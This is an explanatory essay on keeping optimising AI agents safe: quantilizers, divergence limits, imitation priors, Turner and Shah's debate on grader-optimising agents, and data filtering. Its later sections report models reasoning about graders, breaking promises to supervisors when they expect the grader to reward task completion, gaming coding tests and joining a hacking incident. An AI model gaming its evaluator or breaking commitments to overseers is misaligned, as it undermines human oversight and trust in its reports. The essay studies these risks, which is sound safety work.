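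A critic on an alignment forum argued that a quantilizer is equivalent to a perfect optimiser that can output only about log₂(1/q) bits. That is under 7 bits when q is 0.01 and about 20 when q is one in a million. The equivalence holds to within a constant number of bits. If an optimiser can choose any plan that takes n bits to describe, and the prior favours short descriptions, the best of those plans has a probability of roughly 2^−n. A quantilizer with q slightly below that probability must therefore pick that plan or one at least as good. Conversely, in a fixed list of random samples from the prior, a plan from the top 2^−n share will turn up within roughly the first 2^n entries, so an optimiser can point to it with about n bits.

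The critic considered quantilizers a failure because MIRI had already judged that restricting an AI's output wasn't a satisfactory way to control it. Commenters replied that the result depends on the prior. If the prior is the behaviour of a person, a quantilizer with q = 0.25 is like an optimiser that sends 2 bits, which only select one of four things the person might have done anyway. If the prior consists of random computer programs, 20 bits can be enough to specify a short program that does something dangerous, such as starting a second optimiser without any limits.

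The objection therefore doesn't refute the bound. A high q limits how strongly the system selects, but even weak selection can reach a dangerous plan if the proposer gives that plan enough probability.

### How to measure the distance from the prior

A quantilizer limits the ratio Q(a)/P(a) for every plan. Developers of language models usually limit the KL divergence instead, by subtracting a penalty from the reward as training moves the model away from its starting point. They use KL(π, P), the average of log(π(a)/P(a)) over the plans that the new policy π chooses. This average is infinite if π ever chooses a plan that has zero probability under P, so the penalty rules those plans out. But it adds only a small penalty for choosing plans that are rare under P, because the logarithm of a huge ratio is still a modest number.

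Another measure is the *chi-squared divergence*, χ²(π, P), which averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1, so it penalises large ratios much more heavily. The table compares three limits, each just loose enough to allow a quantilizer with q = 0.37. The last column gives the highest probability a system could assign, under each limit, to a plan with a prior of one in a million.

| What the designer limits | Limit | Highest probability allowed |
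|---|---|---|
| Largest ratio to the prior | 2.7 | 0.00027% |
| Chi-squared divergence | 1.7 | 0.13% |
| KL divergence | 1 nat | 9.5% |

A limit on chi-squared divergence from the prior also limits the evaluator's average error on the chosen plans. If the error has a standard deviation of σ under the prior, its average over the chosen plans can exceed its average under the prior by at most σ√χ², where χ² is the divergence. Bakshi and Bose's worst case for N candidates, √(N − 1) standard deviations, matches this bound because choosing one of N equally likely candidates has a chi-squared divergence of N − 1. A limit on KL divergence does not guarantee such a bound when errors are heavy-tailed.

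*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) builds a method on this property. It calls a score reasonable if the score correlates with true reward on the situations and actions that come up under some *base policy*, the ordinary behaviour that the designer had in mind. In a traffic simulator where a few self-driving cars influence the flow, for example, average speed is a reasonable substitute for short journey times, since the two go together when people drive normally. A score can meet this definition and still be wildly wrong in situations that the base policy never reaches.

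Their theory shows that maximising such a score minus a penalty for leaving the base policy can guarantee an improvement in true reward. To see why, measure both rewards in standard deviations under the base policy and let r be their correlation. The score then equals r times the true reward plus an unrelated remainder with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). Since a chi-squared limit restricts how much of a gain can come from the remainder,

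gain in true reward ≥ (gain in score − √((1 − r²) · χ²)) / r

If r = 0.8, χ² = 1, and training raises the score by 0.9 standard deviations, the true reward must rise by at least 0.375 standard deviations. If r were 0.3, the formula would not rule out a loss.

Laidlaw and colleagues also have the penalty compare *occupancy measures*, the distributions of situations and actions that a policy encounters, instead of the action probabilities usually compared for language models. The difference matters when one small departure leads to an unfamiliar situation. If a purchasing agent opens another firm's account page and then fills in the order form normally, nearly all its actions look ordinary for the situation it is in, but a policy that stayed near ordinary behaviour would never have been in that situation.

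The researchers tested the method on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and a language model trained on human feedback. Penalties on occupancy measures gave better true reward in all of them. Penalties on actions were hard to tune in some, because the agent exploited the score when the penalty was weak and barely improved on the base policy when it was strong. Chi-squared penalties were less sensitive to their strength than KL penalties and often gave higher true reward. In practice, the system can't calculate the divergence between occupancy measures exactly, so it has to estimate it with another neural network, which can also make mistakes.

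### When the prior only imitates a trusted person

All these limits protect people only if the prior is safe. Ideally, developers would limit how far a system's behavior departs from that of someone they trust, but they have only a model that learned to predict such people. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell, 2024) shows that using the model instead can defeat the purpose of a KL limit.

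Part of the problem is that an agent can be close to an imitator, and the imitator close to a trusted person, without the agent being close to the person. Suppose the imitator and the final agent behave identically, and once in a thousand times both take an action that the person never takes. The agent's KL divergence from the imitator is zero, and the imitator is close to the person by the measure used to train it. But the agent's KL divergence from the person is infinite, because the agent sometimes does what the person never would.

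A good imitator makes these mistakes because it should be uncertain in new situations. Past data can't settle what the person would do there, so it gives some probability to many actions. Cohen and colleagues analyse an ideal predictor that considers every computable explanation of the person's behaviour and halves an explanation's weight for each extra bit of program length. It therefore takes more evidence to rule out simple behaviour than complex behaviour. Maximising a reward can be simple to describe, even if it is hard to do and nothing like what the person would do.

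Their theorem makes this precise. Let K(x) be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes x. Let ξ be the imitator, U the reward that the agent maximises, and E an event that has never happened before. When E happens, then for any value v below the highest expected reward available, some policy π earns more than v and satisfies

KL(π, ξ) < d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ(h))

with KL measured in bits. Here d is a small constant, and ξ(h) is the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far. The last term is the complexity of a single number, and since v can vary a little, there is some freedom to choose one that is simple. In words, once something simple and new has happened, an agent can get almost the highest possible reward while staying within a modest distance of the imitator.

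The proof pairs each program that explains the person's behaviour with a slightly longer one that makes the same predictions until E happens and then switches to maximising U. Data from before E therefore cannot favour either program, and only its extra length lowers the longer program's weight. If describing the switch takes 29 bits, the imitator gives it a weight of at least about one in 540 million. A KL budget of 20 nats, or about 29 bits, is then enough for the agent to behave as though the switch had occurred. The agent needs this budget only once, because as it starts to act on the switch, the imitator's predictions move towards the programs that contain the switch, and the imitator no longer gives low probability to further actions of the same kind.

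For the purchasing agent, E might be the first order in a new currency. Thousands of records of honest buyers don't show what an honest buyer would do then, because none of them includes such an order. More records make simple new events rarer, but they help surprisingly little. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

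The theorem implies that the agent will do harm only if we also assume that almost the highest possible reward comes only from dangerous behaviour, such as taking control of the process that assigns the reward. Nor does the theorem show that KL is a poor choice of measure. The researchers prove that limiting total variation distance, which adds up the differences in probability, would be worse. With that limit, the only actions that become more likely are the ones that maximise the reward, even if the prior is the trusted person and not an imitation.

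### The teacher who learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument on Mixtral 8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text. In a written conversation, the agent wrote a teacher's lines and the unmodified Mixtral wrote a student's. After each student reply, a separate model rated how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that rating as its reward. Each episode ended after 256 tokens.

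The researchers limited the agent's KL divergence from the original Mixtral during training. They first tried the usual method, a constant penalty per token, but couldn't find a strength that worked. A weak penalty stopped mattering once the agent found a strategy with a high reward, and a strong one kept it from learning at all. So they gave the agent a fixed budget of either 10 or 20 nats for the whole episode. They trained three agents with 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

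With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. When the teacher's line was empty, the student's was too, which counted as neutral and earned 0.5. Silent turns use very few tokens, so many more of them fit into an episode, and the agent switched from double to single spacing to fit in still more. It used much of its budget in the first few turns. After that, the original Mixtral also predicted silence, so staying silent used very little more. With 10 nats, the agent couldn't make silence certain, but it used almost the whole budget moving towards it and partly succeeded.

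An agent with a budget of 10 nats can consistently do something that the original model would do in about one of every 22,000 conversations, since e^10 is about 22,000. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student's remarks with silence. If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of the model but moved further than that from the people whose writing the model had learned to predict.

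They also had GPT-3.5-turbo compare pairs of transcripts. In every comparison, it usually preferred the version with less optimisation.

| Comparison | Less optimised version judged better | Less optimised version judged more complex |
|---|---|---|
| Original model against 10-nat agent | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Original model against 20-nat agent | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 82.3% | 85.7% |

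In longer conversations with the same total budget, the share of empty lines stayed about the same for the 10-nat agents and rose for the 20-nat agents, even though the divergence per token was smaller. A developer who monitors only the average divergence per token could therefore miss a complete change in behaviour.

The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can push an imitator into simple behaviour that people seldom show, even while keeping it close to its prior. It doesn't test the whole theorem, which relies on reward-maximising behaviour being simple because a short program can describe it, whereas silence is simple in its own right. Mixtral is also only a rough approximation of the ideal predictor, and a silent teacher is a harmless failure. The researchers consider current systems too weak to show the predicted failure in full.

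### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious prior, which Cohen had developed in earlier work with Hutter and Neel Nanda. Instead of averaging over all explanations of the person's behaviour, this *pessimistic imitator* keeps a set of the most plausible ones and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Suppose three plausible explanations remain:

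| Action | Explanation 1 | Explanation 2 | Explanation 3 | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order from the usual supplier | 90% | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| Order from a new supplier | 10% | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| Use another firm's account | 0% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

An equally weighted average would give the other firm's account a probability of about 3%, which an optimiser could increase. The pessimistic imitator gives that account a probability of zero, which no finite KL budget can raise. The imitator's probabilities add up to 80%, and with the remaining 20% probability it asks a person what to do.

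If the set includes the true explanation, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the trusted person would. Any policy within a given KL budget of the imitator is then also within that budget of the person. By keeping more explanations in the set, a designer can make it as likely as desired that the true one is included, but the imitator then asks for help more often. These requests become rarer with experience. The earlier work proved that the cubed probability of asking, summed over all time, is finite.

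Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version. The definition requires computations that no machine can carry out, and Cohen and colleagues couldn't test it. An ensemble of trained models might approximate the set of explanations, but they hesitate to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible, because all the models might miss the same explanation. They accept that staying close to human behaviour could limit how far a system surpasses people, and expect it to allow "decently-superhuman performance" but not the best possible performance.

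### Lowering the scores of unfamiliar plans

Designers can also make the evaluator pessimistic. Both options appear in research on agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded experience and can't try anything new. Such an agent estimates an action's value partly from the values of the actions that could follow it. If some of those never occur in the recordings, their values are guesses, and the agent can't find out that a high guess is wrong. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) named this problem *extrapolation error*.

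Their solution, batch-constrained Q-learning, keeps the proposer close to actions in the recordings. In tests on Atari games, *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that existing methods did worse than the policy that produced the recordings. A version of the batch-constrained method adapted to these games did better than all of the existing methods. The strongest methods also had the most stable value estimates, which supports the view that extrapolation error caused the poor performance.

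A pessimistic evaluator leaves the choice of plans open but lowers a score when it has reason to doubt it. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, apply this to best-of-N. They train a small network to reproduce some of the reward model's internal calculations on typical responses from the language model. The small network does this well for responses like those it has seen and badly for unusual ones, so its error α serves as a measure of unfamiliarity. The system then chooses the response with the highest value of

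r(x, y) − λ · α(x, y)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers used a small Llama model to generate up to 512 answers per question. Each cell in the table gives the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

| Questions | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
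| MATH-500, harder mathematics | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard, mixed reasoning | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on school mathematics, the only kind of question the small network had trained on. On the other two sets, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer worked best. The reward model was evidently poor on those questions, and much of the benefit there came from favouring the proposer's typical answers. Although the penalty is part of the evaluator, it is based on what the proposer normally does.

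In 2025, Huang and colleagues proposed keeping the whole distribution of chosen responses close to the proposer's. This approach has strong guarantees, but Yu and colleagues consider it too conservative because it discourages all unusual responses equally, including the good ones. Their own method penalizes individual scores instead, so it can accept an unusual response if its features still look familiar.

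That flexibility makes the protection less certain. A quantilizer's limit holds whatever the evaluator gets wrong, while the penalty works only if α is large for every plan that the evaluator badly overrates. A wide search will tend to find the exceptions. The purchasing agent's plan to "order through the existing account" could be one, because it reads like thousands of ordinary orders and so might receive little penalty. If the proposer suggests such plans once in 10,000 times, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would choose one at most once in 1,000 times.

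## Does it matter what the proposer is trying to do?

A proposer that aims at high scores is more dangerous than one that ignores them, because it looks for the evaluator's mistakes rather than finding them by chance. A quantilizer or best-of-N limits the rate of harm to a multiple of the proposer's rate of harmful plans, so the limit offers little protection if the proposer has worked out which harmful plans the evaluator overrates and mostly proposes those. Alignment researchers disagree about whether giving the proposer better aims is easier than building an evaluator it cannot fool.

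### Four kinds of proposer

We can give a testable definition of what a proposer is trying to do. It aims at high scores if changing the score it predicts for a plan, while keeping the predicted outcome the same, would change how readily it suggests that plan. It aims at an outcome if its suggestions depend on the predicted outcome and not on the predicted score. Other proposers do neither, and simply sample plans or imitate people.

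The purchasing agent's evaluator scores a plan that uses another firm's account at −100 and an ordinary order at −4,300. The table shows how four proposers might come to suggest the bad plan.

| Proposer | Why it would suggest the other firm's account | Chance that 100 candidates include the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Samples without regard to the evaluator | By chance, once in 10,000 plans | 1% |
| Imitates human buyers | Because a few buyers did it, say one in a million | 0.01% |
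| Aims at high scores | Because it predicts a score of −100 | Nearly 100% |
| Aims at honestly bought supplies | Because it mistakes the account for the company's own | Depends on how often it makes that mistake |

If the proposer samples blindly or imitates people, cutting the search budget from 100 candidates to one makes it about a hundred times less likely to suggest a bad plan that the evaluator overrates. The cut makes almost no difference if the proposer aims at high scores, because it would suggest that plan first. Correcting the evaluator also helps less in that case, because the proposer then searches for another plan that the evaluator overrates.

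A real proposer can have a mixture of aims. People sometimes write what their managers want to read, so a model that imitates people will pick up some of that habit. A proposer that aims at an outcome is also only as safe as that outcome. An agent that aims to get supplies by any means would suggest using the other firm's account because that would work, and the evaluator would mistakenly approve the plan.

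### Turner's two children

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that developers should not build agents whose main or only aim is a high score. He imagines a mother who wants her son to work hard and behave well at school, and compares two ways the boy might turn out. *Evaluation-child* wants to do whatever his mother would rate as hard work and good behaviour, so he pictures her reaction to each plan and picks the one he expects her to rate highest. *Value-child* wants to work hard and behave well, and he drops any plan he expects to involve slacking off.

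At first both children study. Then evaluation-child gets to know his mother better. She has a crush on the gym teacher and, without realising it, rates plans higher if they involve being near the teacher, so the boy spends more time by the gym and less on his work. Once he is far more intelligent, he analyses his model of her judgement in detail. He finds that if he draws certain strange marks on a blackboard with his head tilted at 63 degrees, the model returns ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. Value-child may be just as intelligent by then, but he has no reason to look for such a trick, because drawing the marks isn't hard work.

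The general argument starts from the assumption that any evaluator people can build will badly overrate some plans. A proposer that aims for high scores will favour those plans regardless of why they score well, and it finds larger errors as it becomes more capable. The evaluator therefore has to be right about every plan the proposer can think of, and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. Even when candidate plans are generated by chance, choosing the one with the highest score tends to select an overrated plan, an effect called the optimizer's curse. Turner thinks such a proposer brings this effect to full strength.

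He thinks an evaluator for moving a single strawberry would fail in the same way, so he doesn't blame the complexity of human values. He also doesn't expect a smarter evaluator to solve the problem. Checking a plan is often easier than devising one, but that advantage can disappear when the proposer designs the plan to defeat the check. He was about 95% confident that nobody would train an evaluator that is secure against an equally intelligent proposer, and about 90% confident that nobody would train a secure one even if it was reasonably smarter than the proposer.

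Those figures are personal estimates, and the children are a thought experiment. But Kwa and colleagues' automated attack on a reward model shows that a search guided by scores can find highly rated texts that ordinary sampling would miss.

Turner objects to designing an agent to aim at an evaluator's ratings, not to using an evaluator to train it. An agent trained with an evaluator may not end up aiming at the ratings. Suppose a person gives an agent a reward of +1 whenever it touches a diamond. The rewards strengthen whatever computations led the agent to the diamond. The resulting agent may aim at diamonds, at rewards, or at something else that coincided with both.

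He also isn't talking about agents that tamper with the evaluation machinery. Evaluation-child exploits his mother's judgement without touching her brain, and the same problem would arise if the evaluator were a hypothetical question, such as how Albert Einstein would rate a plan after thinking about it for a while. Nor does he object to ordinary choosing. A man who thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is not aiming at a score, though he would be if his only goal in life were to find the plan he would rate as the most fun.

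Turner allows some exceptions. If an agent can choose from only a handful of actions, few of them are likely to fool the evaluator, though he thinks letting it choose any three paragraphs of English is enough to cause serious trouble. An evaluator that accepts only one exact plan can't be fooled, but the designer must already have had that plan.

### Values that steer the search

Turner proposes an agent whose values influence both which plans it thinks of and how it judges them. He defines a value as a collection of learned habits that affect decisions in certain situations. In one story, a boy called value-child is at school when his friends start talking about a video game. He predicts that the conversation will leave him distracted in his maths class. Because he values hard work, this prediction prompts him to look for a way to leave. He asks another boy about a homework problem and walks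 away, without ever ranking all the ways he could spend the morning.

Turner sketches a short program for an agent that makes diamonds. It starts with an empty plan, generates five small changes, adopts a change that it predicts will lead to more diamonds, and repeats. The agent also chooses what to think about next based on how many diamonds it expects to result. Imagining a brilliant manipulator in detail would probably not produce any diamonds, so the agent doesn't pursue that thought and never has to score the manipulator's suggestions.

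Most plans therefore never reach the evaluator. The agent restricts its proposer in this way to serve its own aims. Unlike the laboratory AI in Soares's story, value-child has no reason to want the plans he leaves out, so Turner expects him not to look for the nearest unblocked strategy.

A commenter added that an evaluator can itself reject unlimited search. Suppose an agent considers the plan "score every possible plan and carry out the winner". An evaluator that accounts for its own errors can predict that the winner will probably be overrated, and so give this kind of search a low score. In the earlier example with heavy-tailed errors, such an evaluator would give a higher score to searching 100 plans than to searching 10,000.

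To do that, the evaluator has to know something about its own errors. The commenter assumed that the evaluator approximates an ideal standard and can reason about where it falls short. Another participant had no such standard, but had still learned to distrust some judgements after regretting past decisions and seeing other people fall for propaganda. But an agent that has never discovered its worst errors could approve the larger search.

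Turner also thinks that values can be less exact than an evaluator has to be. One pupil may care slightly more about grades and another about learning, and both will probably do well at school. Someone who lost one of the thousands of small habits that make up a liking for sweets would still like sweets. But if a proposer is trying to fool an evaluator, the evaluator can fail by badly overrating a single plan. In a later essay, *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*, Turner calls robust grading unnecessary as well as extremely hard.

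### Where would the good values come from?

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, accepted that aiming at scores is risky but asked how the alternative avoids the same risk. He argued that considering only two or three plans does not by itself add safety, because those plans are not chosen at random, and safety depends on what they were selected for.

The arithmetic supports him. Choosing the best of three plans provides at most 1.6 bits of selection. If one in a million random plans would do a job, finding one takes about 20 bits, so the proposer has to supply more than 18 of those bits. Small choices also add up, since each choice among five changes in Turner's program provides up to 2.3 bits, and a hundred rounds could provide up to 230.

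Shah's other reply was that instilling the right values may be as hard as building a robust evaluator. The mother might end up with an "almost-value-child", who values doing challenging things that require hard work, so he enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. Or a person training an agent to make diamonds might mistake pictures of diamonds for real ones and reward the plan that produced them, and the agent might come to favour pictures. If the thought "this will make pretty, transparent rocks" led to diamonds during training, the agent might later fill the universe with quartz. By then the agent is pursuing an aim it learned from the evaluator's mistake in training, rather than trying to fool an evaluator.

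So whoever instils the values has to judge the agent's plans accurately during training, and anyone who can do that already has a robust evaluator. Shah called this argument loose, because solving 80% of the problem of judging plans might be enough to instil good values, while an agent that aims for high scores might require solving more than 99% of it.

Turner's case depends on that gap. He thinks the trainer only has to reward the agent correctly in situations that actually come up, until the agent is wise enough to steer its own training. But an evaluator facing a proposer that aims at high scores has to be right about everything the proposer might think of. Shah answered that becoming smarter is risky for any agent, and that some people would destroy themselves if they could edit their own brains. He also thought a good evaluator would examine the proposer's reasoning as well as the finished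 plan. A plan to synthesise a certain DNA sequence and release it in a pond is very hard to judge from its text, but the reasoning behind it may show what the sequence is for.

Another critic pointed out that the agent, not its designers, decides what counts as fooling its values. An agent that values diamonds pursues its own idea of a diamond. Where that idea differs from the programmer's, the agent sees a clever new way to make diamonds in what the programmer considers an exploit. Similarly, a purchasing agent that values cheap supplies for its company would check carefully that an order was cheap. An order placed using another firm's account would easily pass that check, so the agent's caution would protect the wrong aim.

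Turner treats having the wrong values as a separate problem from searching for errors in the evaluator. A child who likes mocha when his father likes latte isn't looking for errors in his father's taste. The distinction is real, but it matters little to the other firm, which pays for the supplies in either case.

Neither researcher claimed that his preferred approach was safe by default. Turner wrote that value-child would kill people if someone gave him bad values. He agreed that even a well-meaning value-child could make terrible mistakes, such as asking a friend to operate on his brain to make him more hardworking. One of an agent's values can also distort its reasoning about another, as when a taste for luxury leads it to see a golden laptop as a way to help the economy. Turner claimed only that such an agent doesn't go looking for its own errors. When a critic objected that nobody had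 a safe substitute for generating several plans and picking the best, Turner replied that he didn't want to avoid planning itself.

Shah agreed that instilling good values would remove the danger. He expected most systems in the near to medium term to pursue outcomes directly, however developers trained them. But he wanted to use strong evaluators during training to produce good aims, and thought the result might be acceptable even if the agent ended up aiming for high scores from the evaluator, provided the evaluator was robust enough.

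In a long exchange, Shah and a supporter of Turner's approach agreed that either approach would benefit greatly from tools that show why a model proposes a plan. The supporter still preferred to instil values, because an agent that aims at scores needs a restraint that it has no motive to preserve. Shah leaned the other way because people don't fully know which values they would want to instil, and may prefer an agent that follows a process they approve of.

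Turner makes a strong case against deliberately building a proposer that aims for high scores. In reply, Shah makes an equally strong case that developers who avoid this still need reliable evaluation, because they have to shape the agent's aims somehow. How much the dispute matters in practice depends on which aims training produces.

### Do trained models reason about their graders?

Models do reason about how they might be evaluated, and in at least one major training run they did so more as training went on. In March 2026, OpenAI published an analysis of its reasoning model o3 during capabilities training, before any safety training. The researchers looked for *metagaming*, which means reasoning about how someone might score or monitor the model's behaviour when this is not part of the task's scenario. It became more common in tests of both capabilities and alignment. The share of alignment-test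 responses in which the model wrote that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage of training included no alignment tasks.

Longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise, since metagaming also increased in a test where the reasoning stayed about the same length. Later training reduced metagaming much more in some tests than in others. On a coding task that was impossible to complete honestly, it fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% between the end of the capabilities stage and the released model. In a test that gave the model a reason to falsify records, it fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The released model may have had better motives in that test, or it may have stopped writing such reasoning down. In a sample of ChatGPT traffic, metagaming appeared in only about 0.03% of the model's turns.

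OpenAI stresses that metagaming is not harmful in itself. Written reasoning is also an unreliable guide to motives. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes chains of thought with so many layers of "they would want me to think" that almost any interpretation fits. The essay *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* gives a sceptical reading of OpenAI's published transcripts.

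A better test is to change what a model has learned about its grader and see whether its behaviour changes to match. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using copies of o3 saved at different points in the same capabilities stage. They trained one copy on thousands of invented articles and memos stating that the grader rewards finishing tasks at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They taught another copy the reverse. This contrast matters because a model that learned only the grader's preference might assume that everyone else shared it.

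Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to complete a coding task. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

| Copy of o3 | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late copy broke its promise about as often before reading the invented documents as after learning that the grader rewards finishing the task. It became mostly honest only after learning that the grader rewards honesty. The team found a similar pattern in a second test of honesty. The team also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Over 14 coding tests, later copies sided more with the grader against users, leadership or the law, while their choices in conflicts that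 didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little.

To check the method, the researchers trained other models to please a known party and tested whether the method could identify it. It usually did, but a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests. The researchers also examined two models that Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI risk, had trained in a way that taught them to cheat on coding tests. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points in a version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the original model, and 15 points in a version of Kimi K2.5, compared with 2 in the original. Cheating alone wouldn't prove that a model aims at scores, since it could be a narrow habit of skipping hard tests, but the larger shift on an unrelated matter of style suggests something more general.

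This is the most direct evidence so far that training can produce a proposer that aims for high scores. But it comes from one training run and mostly short coding tasks, and the copies of o3 had not yet had safety training. The invented documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. The method also cannot distinguish a model that pursues high scores for their own sake from one that uses them to protect some other aim, such as by avoiding further changes to itself.

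Evidence from other models supports this. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the model never mentioned grading. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research investigated a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents' most common reason for joining in was to learn how their scorer worked.

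Shah's point about instilling values also has experimental support. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained a model to follow rules that included never gaming an evaluation. When later training rewarded the model for gaming coding tests, it learned to do so anyway. A developer who instils good values early therefore still needs sound grading in later training.

A proposer's safety is also harder to measure when the proposer aims at scores. Forecasts of rare behaviour, and limits such as a quantilizer's, need an estimate of how often the proposer suggests harmful plans. How often the late copies of o3 broke promises depended on what they expected the grader to reward. A developer who tested them in a setting where the copies expected it to reward honesty would have found a rate of 9%, but could have seen 87% in one where they expected it to reward finished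 work.

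## Can training keep dangerous plans out of the proposer's reach?

Training can make a dangerous plan rare, and filtering the training text can keep the proposer from learning facts the plan depends on. Neither protects much against a system that can look up those facts or work them out. Later training can also make a rare plan common if the proposer produces it and is rewarded.

### Making a plan rare, unknown or impossible

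Suppose the purchasing agent could get into another firm's account through the supplier's password-reset procedure. A developer could train the agent to propose this less often. The developer could instead remove every description of the procedure from the training text, so that the agent doesn't know how it works. Or they could try to build an agent that couldn't work out the procedure even if it could read the supplier's website.

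Only the last of these, an inability to work out dangerous plans, would hold against a strong search. A plan with a low probability will probably turn up if the search draws enough plans. An agent that lacks the necessary knowledge can gain it by reading the supplier's help page or trying the reset form, and a search through many sequences of steps will include some that do this. But an agent that can't learn how an unfamiliar website works can't order from a new supplier either. Harmful plans can consist of harmless steps, so the ability to work out a bad plan is often the same ability that makes the agent useful.

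### Leaving facts out of the training text

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how long knowledge left out of a model's training stays missing. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, after removing text on biology that might help someone make a weapon. Their strictest filter removed documents containing at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the documents in the main training phase and 9% in the final one. They then tested the models with questions on harmless topics close to the dangerous ones. The filtered models scored about as well as chance when each possible answer was presented separately, and they showed no apparent loss of general knowledge.

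The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models for another 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Filtering withstood this far better than safeguards added after training, which usually fail within a few hundred steps. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful topics. It quickly stopped working even when the further training used only unrelated encyclopedia articles, which did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

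That is strong evidence that filtering removes knowledge more thoroughly than later training does. The resistance is still modest in absolute terms, since 305 million tokens is less than a thousandth of the models' initial training data. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can run 100 steps of training can run thousands more. They expect an attacker's main obstacle to be getting good data, because the texts and questions in their study cost other researchers over $200,000 to make.

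An agent with a search tool may be able to recover filtered knowledge without further training. When the researchers put a relevant paper's abstract in the prompt, models trained on filtered data answered questions about it well. Combining circuit breaking with filtering prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood both further training and an abstract in the prompt. The researchers note that a person who can search for such text doesn't need the model to find it, so a model that only retrieves it adds little danger. That argument is less reassuring for an agent that searches and acts by itself.

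The team also tried adding false information about biology to the training text. This often made the filtered models score higher on the dangerous topics, perhaps because it taught them enough vocabulary to guess well.

These experiments tested whether models know certain facts, not whether they can work them out. The models were also much weaker than the best open models of the time. A more capable model might infer some of the missing facts from the biology that remained.

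### Removing hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

A test on a much stronger model gave a weaker result. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of its Kimi K3. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company found that the model was getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws, although nobody had set out to teach it this. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

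Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and three attempts to make the software run code of the attacker's choosing. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%.

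So the cuts removed less than 10 of the 57 percentage points the model had gained. More attempts could make up much of the difference. If every task were equally hard, the released model would need just over four attempts to match the other version's results in three. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so the true number is probably higher.

The effect was probably small for two reasons. First, Moonshot cut material only from the later stages of training, so the model kept whatever Kimi K3 had already learned about hacking. Second, exploiting a flaw mostly requires reading code, finding mistakes and testing guesses, which ordinary coding tasks also teach. O'Brien and colleagues expect filtering to work best on precise facts that appear in only a small part of the training text. If hacking is mainly a use of general coding skill, no filter could remove it without making the model worse at programming.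 Moonshot's comparison doesn't show how much each reason contributed.

### Does reinforcement learning find new solutions?

Whether a low prior survives later training depends partly on what that training can discover. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning on checked answers only makes solutions the model could already reach more common or also finds new ones. If it can't find new solutions, a plan that the model effectively never suggested before this training will stay out of reach, but if it can, a low prior only delays the plan.

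Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after such training. They used *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. In one training run, success on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems, while pass@256 fell. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made existing solutions easier to find but added no new ones. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written solutions, did let the trained model solve more problems.

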